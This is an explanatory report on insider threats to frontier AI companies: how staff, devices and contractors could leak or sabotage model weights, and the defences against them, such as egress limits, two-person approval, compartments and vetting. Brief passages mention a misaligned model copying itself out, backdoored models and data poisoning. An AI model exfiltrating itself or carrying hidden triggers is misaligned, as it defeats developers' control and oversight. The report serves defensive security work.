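# Insider Threats and Device Security at AI Companies

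## How staff and their devices can expose model weights

An insider threat is the risk that an employee, contractor or other person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information will harm the organisation through that access. The insider may act on purpose or by mistake, or somebody else may have coerced them or taken over their account. Every organisation with secrets faces this risk, but it is more concentrated at companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, because so much of what these companies own is in one set of files, the model weights.

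A model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are stored in files. Anyone who has a copy of those files can run the model without its developer. An outsider must break into the company to get a copy, but a researcher who trains the model already has access to the company's systems, as does anyone who has taken control of that researcher's laptop.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the accumulated improvements in method. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's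 architecture, the structure that determines how the weights are used. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer can neither monitor what the copy does nor take it back.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that, as a company approaches fully automated AI research, more of a model's value will come from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. This would give rivals a newer motive for theft, because they could use a stolen model to do research as well as to serve customers.

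Algorithmic know-how, such as the architecture or a better way to train, is also valuable, but it leaks differently. It is small. An engineer can carry it out of the building in memory and pass it on over dinner, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly for this reason: they are the easier thing to protect. (It later gave algorithmic insights a report of their own.)

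Because model weights are so large, companies can protect them with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Ideas have no equivalent defence. One of RAND's examples is a server that holds the weights and returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes would leave in a year, and a one-terabyte model would take some 285 years. However, a thief could store each weight in four bits and still have a decent model, and a quarter of the weights might suffice for some designs, so RAND advised companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual one. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take about 28 years. This protection depends on the model being far larger than the outputs that staff legitimately need, and Thiergart and colleagues state that companies will need other controls if this stops being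 true. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are extremely useful and nearly free or ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

A malicious insider steals deliberately. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was sentenced in 2012 to four years in prison for stealing the company's trade secrets before boarding a plane to China.

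Careless insiders are more common than malicious ones. According to RAND, Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after credentials for their systems ended up in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In 2023, it emerged that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a one-terabyte model.

An insider is compromised when someone else acts through them or their account. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, attackers got into an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They installed software to record the employee's keystrokes, then used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Insiders can also be compromised through coercion. RAND describes adversaries who talk an employee into a small breach of the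 rules, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating.

These categories overlap, especially in cases of recruitment. An intelligence service doesn't have to tell an employee whom they are helping. RAND points out that a recruiter can fit the story to the target's convictions, describing a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is advancing too fast, or a plan for transparency to someone who wants more openness. A payment can look like a fee for trying out a new product. An employee recruited this way might sincerely describe themselves as a whistleblower, or say they had done nothing wrong.

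A request for the weights looks the same on the server whether it comes from a dishonest employee or from someone using an employee's stolen password, because both use a valid account. This makes the blurred line between these cases less important for a security team. RAND accordingly notes that measures against dishonest employees also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or seize their devices. The remedies before and after an incident still differ, since training helps careless employees but does little to stop a spy.

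### Routes from a person to the weights

The most direct way to exfiltrate model weights, or move them out of a company without permission, is through read access to the cluster, the linked servers on which the company trains and runs its models. Anyone who can open the weight files can copy them, and the copying may look like ordinary work because researchers load weights to adjust a model, debug it or study its internals. RAND observed that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give the user full access. Researchers may also copy weights to other servers and lose track of the copies. Companies reduce this risk by restricting information to named people who need it for their work (compartments) and by requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions (dual authorisation).

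Most employees have no reason to open the model weights, but an attacker can still reach the weights through their laptops. A laptop or phone used for work, called an endpoint, holds passwords, cryptographic keys and session tokens, which are data that a server issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A thief who copies a token can often act as that user without a password or a second factor. Phishing can also give an attacker this access. RAND cites a phishing service, rented out for $400 a month, that defeated common forms of multifactor authentication.

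In the 2022 Uber breach, an attacker deceived one employee into giving up access, then logged in to the company's console for SentinelOne, a security product, and used it to run code on other machines. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products like SentinelOne record activity on each device, flag suspicious patterns and let defenders isolate machines. This access to many devices also makes them useful to intruders. Attackers also have reason to impersonate staff outside research. RAND's interviewees worried about "break glass" access, the emergency powers that operations staff or a legal department may hold over every relevant encryption key.

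A company can make a stolen password less useful by combining managed devices with device authorisation. It owns and configures managed devices, and can inspect, lock or erase them remotely. Device authorisation grants access only to devices that the company recognises and whose condition it has checked. The strongest evidence of that condition is attestation, a signed report from the device's security chip describing its hardware and running software.

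These measures do little if hostile code is already on a laptop with access to the weights. Software runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, and AI developers run a lot of software written by outsiders. In December 2022, attackers compromised a component used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. In 2018, someone slipped malicious code into a popular JavaScript package, and programmers downloaded it eight million times over almost two months before anyone noticed. AI agents that act on an employee's behalf create the same risk. Application allowlisting, which lets a device run only approved programs, addresses this risk directly but hinders people whose job is to try new code.

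An attacker who controls several laptops at once can also defeat dual authorisation. In RAND's example, the attacker uses one employee's device to propose a malicious change overnight and another's to approve it. RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours so that other people have time to see the change.

Removable media can bring attacks into a company and carry model weights out. RAND priced a USB drive that injects keystrokes at $80, and a charging-style cable with a hidden chip for remote control at $180. A pocket-sized drive can hold a frontier model. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data being copied, uploaded or sent and blocks or reports it, exists partly to catch this kind of copying. Even at the highest level of protection, Thiergart and colleagues require companies to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the egress limit, so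 the approved way to move a full set of weights between sites would be to carry them on a drive.

The last route is physical access to devices. RAND recounts that thieves disguised as night cleaners fitted keystroke recorders to computers at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Devices are also exposed when staff take them home, to hotels or across borders. US border officers pressed an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory into letting them search his NASA-issued phone. RAND also reports that almost 12% of the more than 20,000 American data breaches in one public record had some physical element.

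Real intrusions combine these routes, as the one at LastPass did. RAND therefore warns that extra spending on defense against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security is still exposed if it has forgotten about a second copy of the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the same RAND study. Its team interviewed 32 people, among them government security specialists, senior staff of frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. From the interviews and the literature it compiled 38 attack vectors, that is, ways to reach or carry off weights, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to military takeover. A vector normally made the list only if the team found evidence that somebody had carried it out in the real world, or if enough experts vouched for it. Five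 vectors come under human intelligence:

- bribes and cooperation
- extortion
- placing a trained candidate in a job
- gaining leverage over the organisation itself, for instance as an investor
- access that the organisation's own leaders approve

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class against an average technology company with only basic protection. By their ratings, eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

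| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND asks about staff | What RAND asks about devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Security training on joining; the lowest privileges that the role needs | One device per person; multifactor authentication; antivirus software; updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts (OC2) | Regular training; phishing drills | No weights on laptops; encrypted disks; hardware security keys; remote deactivation of lost devices |
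| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Background checks for all; screening every six months for people with sensitive access; an insider threat programme | Network access only for devices that comply with policy; USB ports closed to unapproved devices; critical updates within two days |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | A reliability programme for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests | Application allowlisting; stripped-down operating systems; automatic verification before connection; no unauthorised phones near the network |
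| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Nobody works on the system alone; personal protection for people who handle sensitive material | An isolated network; frequent inspection for tampering; cameras, radios and ports physically removed or disabled |

RAND's security levels first account for insider threats at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against its own staff.

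RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in its OC3 category because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The insider in this category is someone like a disgruntled employee. An agent whom an intelligence service trained for years before the job interview is also an insider, but has a state's resources and belongs with the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. A company that reaches SL3 therefore still faces some insider threats.

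RAND offered its security levels for calibration and said it did not intend them as a complete standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The feasibility scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion in 2024, and RAND expected some to change substantially. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

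### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, aims to make American AI companies able to reach SL5 within months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the group with Philip Reiner, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, which would put them at the point where the security levels begin to account for insiders.

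The group published version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Reiner and a colleague named only as Guy wrote it. Security staff from AI companies contributed, and the acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft's 43 controls, grouped into ten families, specify what SL5 would add to or change in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

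The paper's target date is 2028 or 2029, so the authors prioritise measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings, chips with new security features and an organisation that can vet its staff in depth. They plan against an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In their design, weights stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and every job in the company has one of five sensitivity levels. They leave open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help.

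The draft has little on ordinary laptops. Its control on identifying devices, for example, covers the AI chips inside the enclaves. That fits a document about long lead times, since a company can reconfigure a laptop in an afternoon, but RAND's benchmarks remain more useful for work devices. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to a later version.

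### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's Llama spread online in March 2023, shortly after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked, and attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, people who legitimately held the files seem to have passed them on, without a break-in.

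The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found as of December 2025 no publicly confirmed case of model weights being stolen from a company's own guarded systems.

A lack of reported thefts is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. Most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before discovery, according to RAND, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Llama and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Thiergart and colleagues based their March 2026 threat model on what states stand to gain, and cited no past theft.

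## Limiting what each person can see and do

A company may never find out that somebody has copied its weights, so security teams start by reducing how many people can copy them. They follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person, program and device only the access its current task requires. At an AI developer, this means limiting who can read the weights, who can change them, and who knows the methods used to produce them.

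### Reducing access step by step

The team first lists every copy of the model, along with who can read each copy and who can change it. A frontier model exists in many copies: checkpoints that training software saves at intervals, backups, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, copies at each cloud provider, and copies that researchers made for experiments and forgot. File permissions show only some of the people with access. An administrator who can grant permissions effectively has access, and so does anyone who can reset a researcher's login, restore a backup or install code on the servers that load the model. The team also lists automated accounts, because anyone who controls one can use its access.

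Next, the team moves the copies of the weights that the company needs into a few guarded storage locations and deletes the others. Technical rules can keep the remaining copies there. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using its cloud providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

Once the team knows where the copies are, it can remove standing access, which is permission an account keeps even when its owner isn't using it. People accumulate standing access as they change projects, and few report having too much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Among other things, the drive reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer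 data, though the company gave no figures.

People who still need the weights get access for one task and a limited time. A researcher who needs two four-hour sessions a week would have access for less than 5% of the week. Someone who stole that researcher's credentials at a random moment would usually be unable to reach the weights without waiting for the next session or making a request that other people could see. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour for a similar reason.

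Many tasks that seem to require the weights need only the results of running them, so the team can often replace file access with a narrow interface. Someone testing a model's answers can send prompts to a server. Someone adapting a model can submit training data and settings, and get back the name of the new model instead of its files. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, is harder to serve this way because it examines the numbers inside the model, but a researcher often wants a chart or a set of averages, which a server can compute and return.

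Interfaces leak too, but a company can close one. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that date, recounts that Mythos Preview was within their reach for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had used the model without ever holding its weights, so once the key stopped working they had nothing left to run. (Someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can train an imitation of it, so interfaces need limits on volume as well.)

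The company requires dual authorisation for the few jobs that do involve moving whole files, such as a transfer to a new data centre.

Someone also has to be responsible for the access rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' published safety frameworks and the law to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal AI systems. The public record was fairly detailed on access controls, sandboxes and monitoring, but it did not identify who writes the access policy that those controls enforce. The paper acknowledges that companies may well have someone in this role. Where they don't, permissions can drift, because reviewers look at each change separately and nobody checks their combined effect. A company can guard against this by naming one person who repeats the inventory regularly and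 has the authority to remove permissions.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of turning against the company, and that people turn independently of one another. The chance of at least one malicious insider among *n* people in a year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If 200 people can each act alone, that is about 18% a year. If only 20 can, it is about 2%. Over five years, the chances rise to about 63% and 10%.

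The true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. At 0.01% a year, the larger group has about a 2% chance of containing a malicious insider and the smaller group 0.2%. At 1%, the chances are 87% and 18%. The smaller group is safer across this range, so a company should shorten the list even if it doesn't know the true rate.

The calculation overstates the benefit of small groups because it assumes that people turn against the company at random. An intelligence service that wants the weights will pick a target, and cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 makes each of them more worth recruiting. A company can partly offset this by vetting 20 people far more deeply than it could vet 200.

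### What dual authorisation adds

If every export needs two people, a malicious insider cannot complete one alone. Under the same assumptions, the yearly chance that a group of *n* people contains at least two malicious insiders is 1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, where the last term is the chance of exactly one.

| People with access | Chance of at least one malicious insider, who can act alone | Chance of at least two, who must act together |
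|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Requiring a second person thus reduces the risk from the group of 200 about as much as cutting the group to 20 would. Doing both lowers the risk to around one in 5,000 a year. The two malicious insiders would also have to find each other, which is dangerous for both.

The weakest assumption here is that each person's chance of being malicious is independent of everyone else's. Friends may share a grievance, and a recruiter who has won over one employee can ask for an introduction to another. If having one malicious insider meant a one in ten chance of a second, the figure for 20 people would be 0.2%, ten times the figure in the table.

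Requiring approval offers less protection when approvers don't scrutinize requests. If a busy approver who trusts their colleagues approves one bad request in ten, an insider who can try ten times, with no consequences for refused requests, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore investigate refused requests, not just close them. It can also help approvers stay attentive by keeping exports rare, having the system choose the approver, and requiring requesters to state which model is moving, where to, and why. Junior approvers must be able to refuse senior researchers without facing retaliation.

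An insider who has stolen a colleague's credentials can both make a request and approve it, which returns the group of 20 to a risk of about 2%. Requiring the approver to touch a physical security key helps, because a copied password alone is then not enough. The delay that RAND suggested also gives other people time to notice. Administrators who can change the approval rule need a separate rule, because otherwise one of them could switch off the requirement, export the file and switch it back on.

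### Egress limits

Dual authorisation governs requests that go through the proper channel, while an egress limit also slows down someone who has found a way round it. The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate. A model with 500 billion parameters (another word for weights) at two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

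| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Weights cut from 16 bits to 4 | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| RAND's cautious assumption, a tenth of the size | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days |

A cap of 1 megabit per second still allows more than a thousand times as much data as RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour. Text is compact, so much legitimate work would fit under this cap. At roughly four bytes per token, the cap allows about 31,000 tokens a second, which is ample for a research team but far too little for a public service with millions of users. Companies therefore need separate arrangements for the servers that answer customers.

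The cap has to apply to the combined traffic across all connections. If a company instead limits each of 20 connections to 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses all of them can move the full terabyte in under five days. Somebody also has to monitor the traffic, because even with a total cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief who goes unnoticed can move the terabyte in 93 days.

Even a well-built cap has gaps. Compressed copies get out faster, as the table shows, and even part of a model may be worth stealing. The cap also doesn't stop anyone from leaving with a drive or an idea, since neither has to cross the network.

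### Anthropic's egress and two-party controls

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it applies these ideas. Its May 2025 report *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary" egress controls, which limit data leaving its network, as one of more than 100 security measures. (ASL-3 is a level in the company's safety policy.) Its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use that might be a theft of weights. The company hoped in time to set limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out before being detected. The work had already had a side benefit, because the company had to learn where its outgoing data was going before it could limit it.

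By April 2026, Anthropic no longer used the word "preliminary" to describe its network-level limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. These limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to spot. A model of that size would take several times as long to move as the one in the table, but the company did not publish the rate it allows. Under its two-party rule, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. This is stricter than dual authorisation for exports alone, because it also covers people who only want to view them. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid.

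In August Anthropic added that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless somebody has approved the connection. Previously, the clusters allowed connections unless somebody objected.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these controls work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls for weights, including the two-party rule and egress limits, and notes that the company redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The published threat model also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, the people this kind of control most directly concerns.

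### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Standard takes the same measures much further. Its *Security Architecture Overview* divides a company's isolated network into two parts. Systems that need the weights to train, run, adapt or examine a model sit in small weight enclaves. Other research takes place in the rest of the isolated network, where AI models carry out experiments in confined environments. Most researchers could therefore work on the isolated network without entering an enclave.

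An enclave contains as little software as possible and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, so a researcher couldn't write a short script to look at the weights and run it the same afternoon. The bandwidth limit at the boundary is physical because a software limit fails when an attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. The physical limit is meant to hold even if the other measures fail. Critical operations on the models need dual authorisation, and people in the most sensitive rooms work in pairs.

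In this design, as with narrow interfaces, an attacker may be able to combine several authorised operations to leak data. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The overview suggests restricting enclaves to larger, pre-assembled operations that somebody has checked individually and in combination, but acknowledges that this may make a company's systems more complicated to build.

A second difficulty is that each enclave must sit in one building, while companies increasingly train across several sites that have to exchange large amounts of data. Since transfers above the limit have to go on encrypted drives, the paper's speculative workaround is to train at separate sites and carry the updates between them once a day. Distributed training may still turn out to be infeasible under the rule, which the paper lists as an open question.

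### Write access and sabotage

An insider can do serious harm without taking anything. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. According to online rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 AI chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November Reuters reported that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and accused him of tampering with code.

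The cost is disputed, but an intern with ordinary research access could apparently disrupt his colleagues' work. The relevant controls on changes are keeping each person's jobs separate, having someone else review shared code before it runs, and logging who altered what. An egress limit or a second signature on exports would not have helped.

Sabotage can also be much harder to notice than a failed training run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a research programme into backdoors in AI models by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that does not show up in ordinary tests but appears when the model meets a particular trigger. The researchers found ways to detect some backdoors, but methods that look for oddities in the weights were much less effective on large models. Large language models also have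 so many possible triggers that traditional detection is impractical. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. A company that suspects tampering can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but only if the saboteur could not have changed that copy and the fault is not in training data or code that the company would use again.

This is a reason to apply dual authorisation to changes as well as exports. Anthropic requires human review before code enters its shared codebases, and automated tests check that new infrastructure code hasn't broken security rules. Review covers most of the important code for model development and infrastructure but only some research code. Researchers write a lot of short-lived code, and requiring review of every line would slow them considerably. The ByteDance case suggests that this gap in review matters most where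 one person's experimental code can affect other people's training runs.

### Compartments for ideas

None of these measures does much to protect the methods behind a model, which RAND covered in a separate report in July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals a training method, rather than a single model, can use it to improve every model they build afterwards, provided they have the chips and engineers to do so.

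The experts whom RAND consulted pointed out that even the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Because people can remember an idea like this, the report mainly recommends dividing information into compartments to limit who knows the whole idea.

The team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed in their own time, and eight experts gave longer interviews. The experts rated the feasibility of attacks, as in the study of weights, and judged how far defences could reduce them. The team then compared the two sets of scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong for their purpose.

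The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. RAND carried over 38 from its work on weights and added six that apply specifically to ideas:

- drawing insights out of people in conversation
- former employees
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The experts consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the greatest concern, and they were as worried about careless talk at conferences and social events as about spies. They also judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or leaks by former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

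RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5, its security levels for model weights. Each ISL includes all the measures of the ISLs below it and builds on the measures of the SL with the same number.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments; basic controls, such as private test versions of models |
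| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and keep lists of who those people are |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code words and their own confidentiality agreements; login systems enforce membership, and the company monitors what passes between compartments |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users; the most sensitive insights need two people or a team to open |
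| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments; physical procedures govern any transfer between them |

At ISL4, a spy who gets through the hiring process should be able to access only one area of research. According to the report, such a person would be difficult to detect, so limiting what they can learn is the more dependable defence. Software can also leak information between compartments. For example, an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another.

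The expert panel is small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore better evidence about how ideas leak than about how much secrecy a research team can tolerate.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a policy of compartments, known as "information tenting", that sharply reduced the number of people who could see its new algorithms. During work on the model that became o1, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that the tents were very tight at first, so people had access to everything or nothing. The company later began giving people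 access to the particular parts they needed. Narrower tents take more administration than broad ones, but they give members less access that their work doesn't require.

### The cost to research speed

The main objection to these limits is that they slow research. Researchers borrow methods from neighbouring projects, load a colleague's model to see why it fails, and try an idea an hour after having it. Approvals interrupt this work, and compartments can leave two teams solving the same problem without knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to reshape how companies operate at ISL4 and ISL5. They note that the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

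RAND's experts argued about these limits more than about most topics. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified that burden for a particular company. The study collected opinions on this question and did not measure how much research is lost to a given control.

One reply is that the early steps are cheap. Most employees never need the weights and lose nothing when the company removes their access. It also makes sense to shorten the list before adding checks. If 200 people each lose ten minutes of an eight-hour day to access requests, the company loses the work of about four full-time employees. If only 20 people need to make requests, it loses less than half of one. (These figures are again only illustrative.)

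A company can also protect some assets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for the fourth level for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Its researchers could then discuss methods fairly freely, but very few of them could open the weight files.

The last reply is to accept the loss. During the security drive of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed its next frontier model by six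 weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Both episodes show that a leading developer will give up time for security when it judges the danger serious enough, but they covered much more than access limits, so they don't show how much time access limits alone would take.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns safety. Interpretability researchers have some of the best reasons to open the weights, so making access difficult may slow the work of finding out whether a model is dangerous. Compartments also hide projects from colleagues who might have raised an alarm. RAND includes protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, the same level at which compartments first appear. These channels don't help employees whose compartments kept them from seeing a problem, so a company that uses compartments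 also needs at least a few people outside the project teams who are allowed to see across them.

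## Screening employees and contractors

Once a company has cut the number of people who can access its model weights, it can look more closely at those who remain. Screening, or vetting, means checking that people are who they claim to be, looking for anything in their history or circumstances that makes them a risk, and repeating these checks later. The US government vets its staff with a questionnaire, then an investigation that includes interviews, then a decision (RAND, 2026). An AI company can follow much the same process, but it lacks most of the government's records and legal powers.

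### Grading roles by possible damage

The company should first grade each role by the damage a person in it could do, because uniform screening would be excessive for some people and inadequate for others. Potential damage often doesn't match seniority. For example, a junior administrator who can restore backups may be able to copy the model weights, while the head of marketing may have no access to them.

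The Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that for most foreign staff, companies need only check their immigration status and whether they are on government lists of restricted people. Staff who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

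The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is more detailed. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the protected models and security-critical infrastructure.

| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
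| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also giving notice of travel; dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | As for SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. Any dual authorisation involving the weights must include at least one SenL-5 custodian. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort.

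People at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for US security clearance applicants. The company may check their answers only against sources that a private firm can lawfully use. The form is a lot to ask of someone who will never have access to a model, and a company could reasonably ask less of staff at the lowest levels. The completed forms are also a security risk, because they list debts, relatives and past troubles that someone recruiting an insider would want to know about. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company should guard the forms about as carefully as it guards model weights.

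### Verifying identity

Every later check depends on confirming the applicant's identity. If an applicant uses someone else's name, a criminal records search returns that person's record. North Korea exploits this weakness by placing skilled programmers in remote jobs abroad and using their salaries to fund its weapons programmes.

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) describes how the scheme works. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FBI and the State Department issued it together with ten allied nations. Greig (2026) adds details from a newer FBI notice in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*. The usual steps are:

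1. The worker acquires an identity by forging documents, using stolen ones, or paying somebody for images of their real ones.
2. The worker applies for jobs, often with help. Some pay freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to apply for as many openings as possible.
3. The worker takes a remote interview in disguise, sometimes with manipulated video, or sends a paid stand-in. Some stand-ins even meet the employer in person.
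4. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The address belongs to a host, who connects the laptop to the internet and sets up remote access, so that the worker appears to be logging in from there. A house full of such machines is known as a laptop farm. Some hosts post the laptop abroad instead.
5. The worker does the job, or hands it to a cheaper freelancer and keeps the difference.
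6. The salary goes to an account in another person's name. That person takes a fee and sends the rest on.

The US Treasury estimated that North Korean IT worker schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

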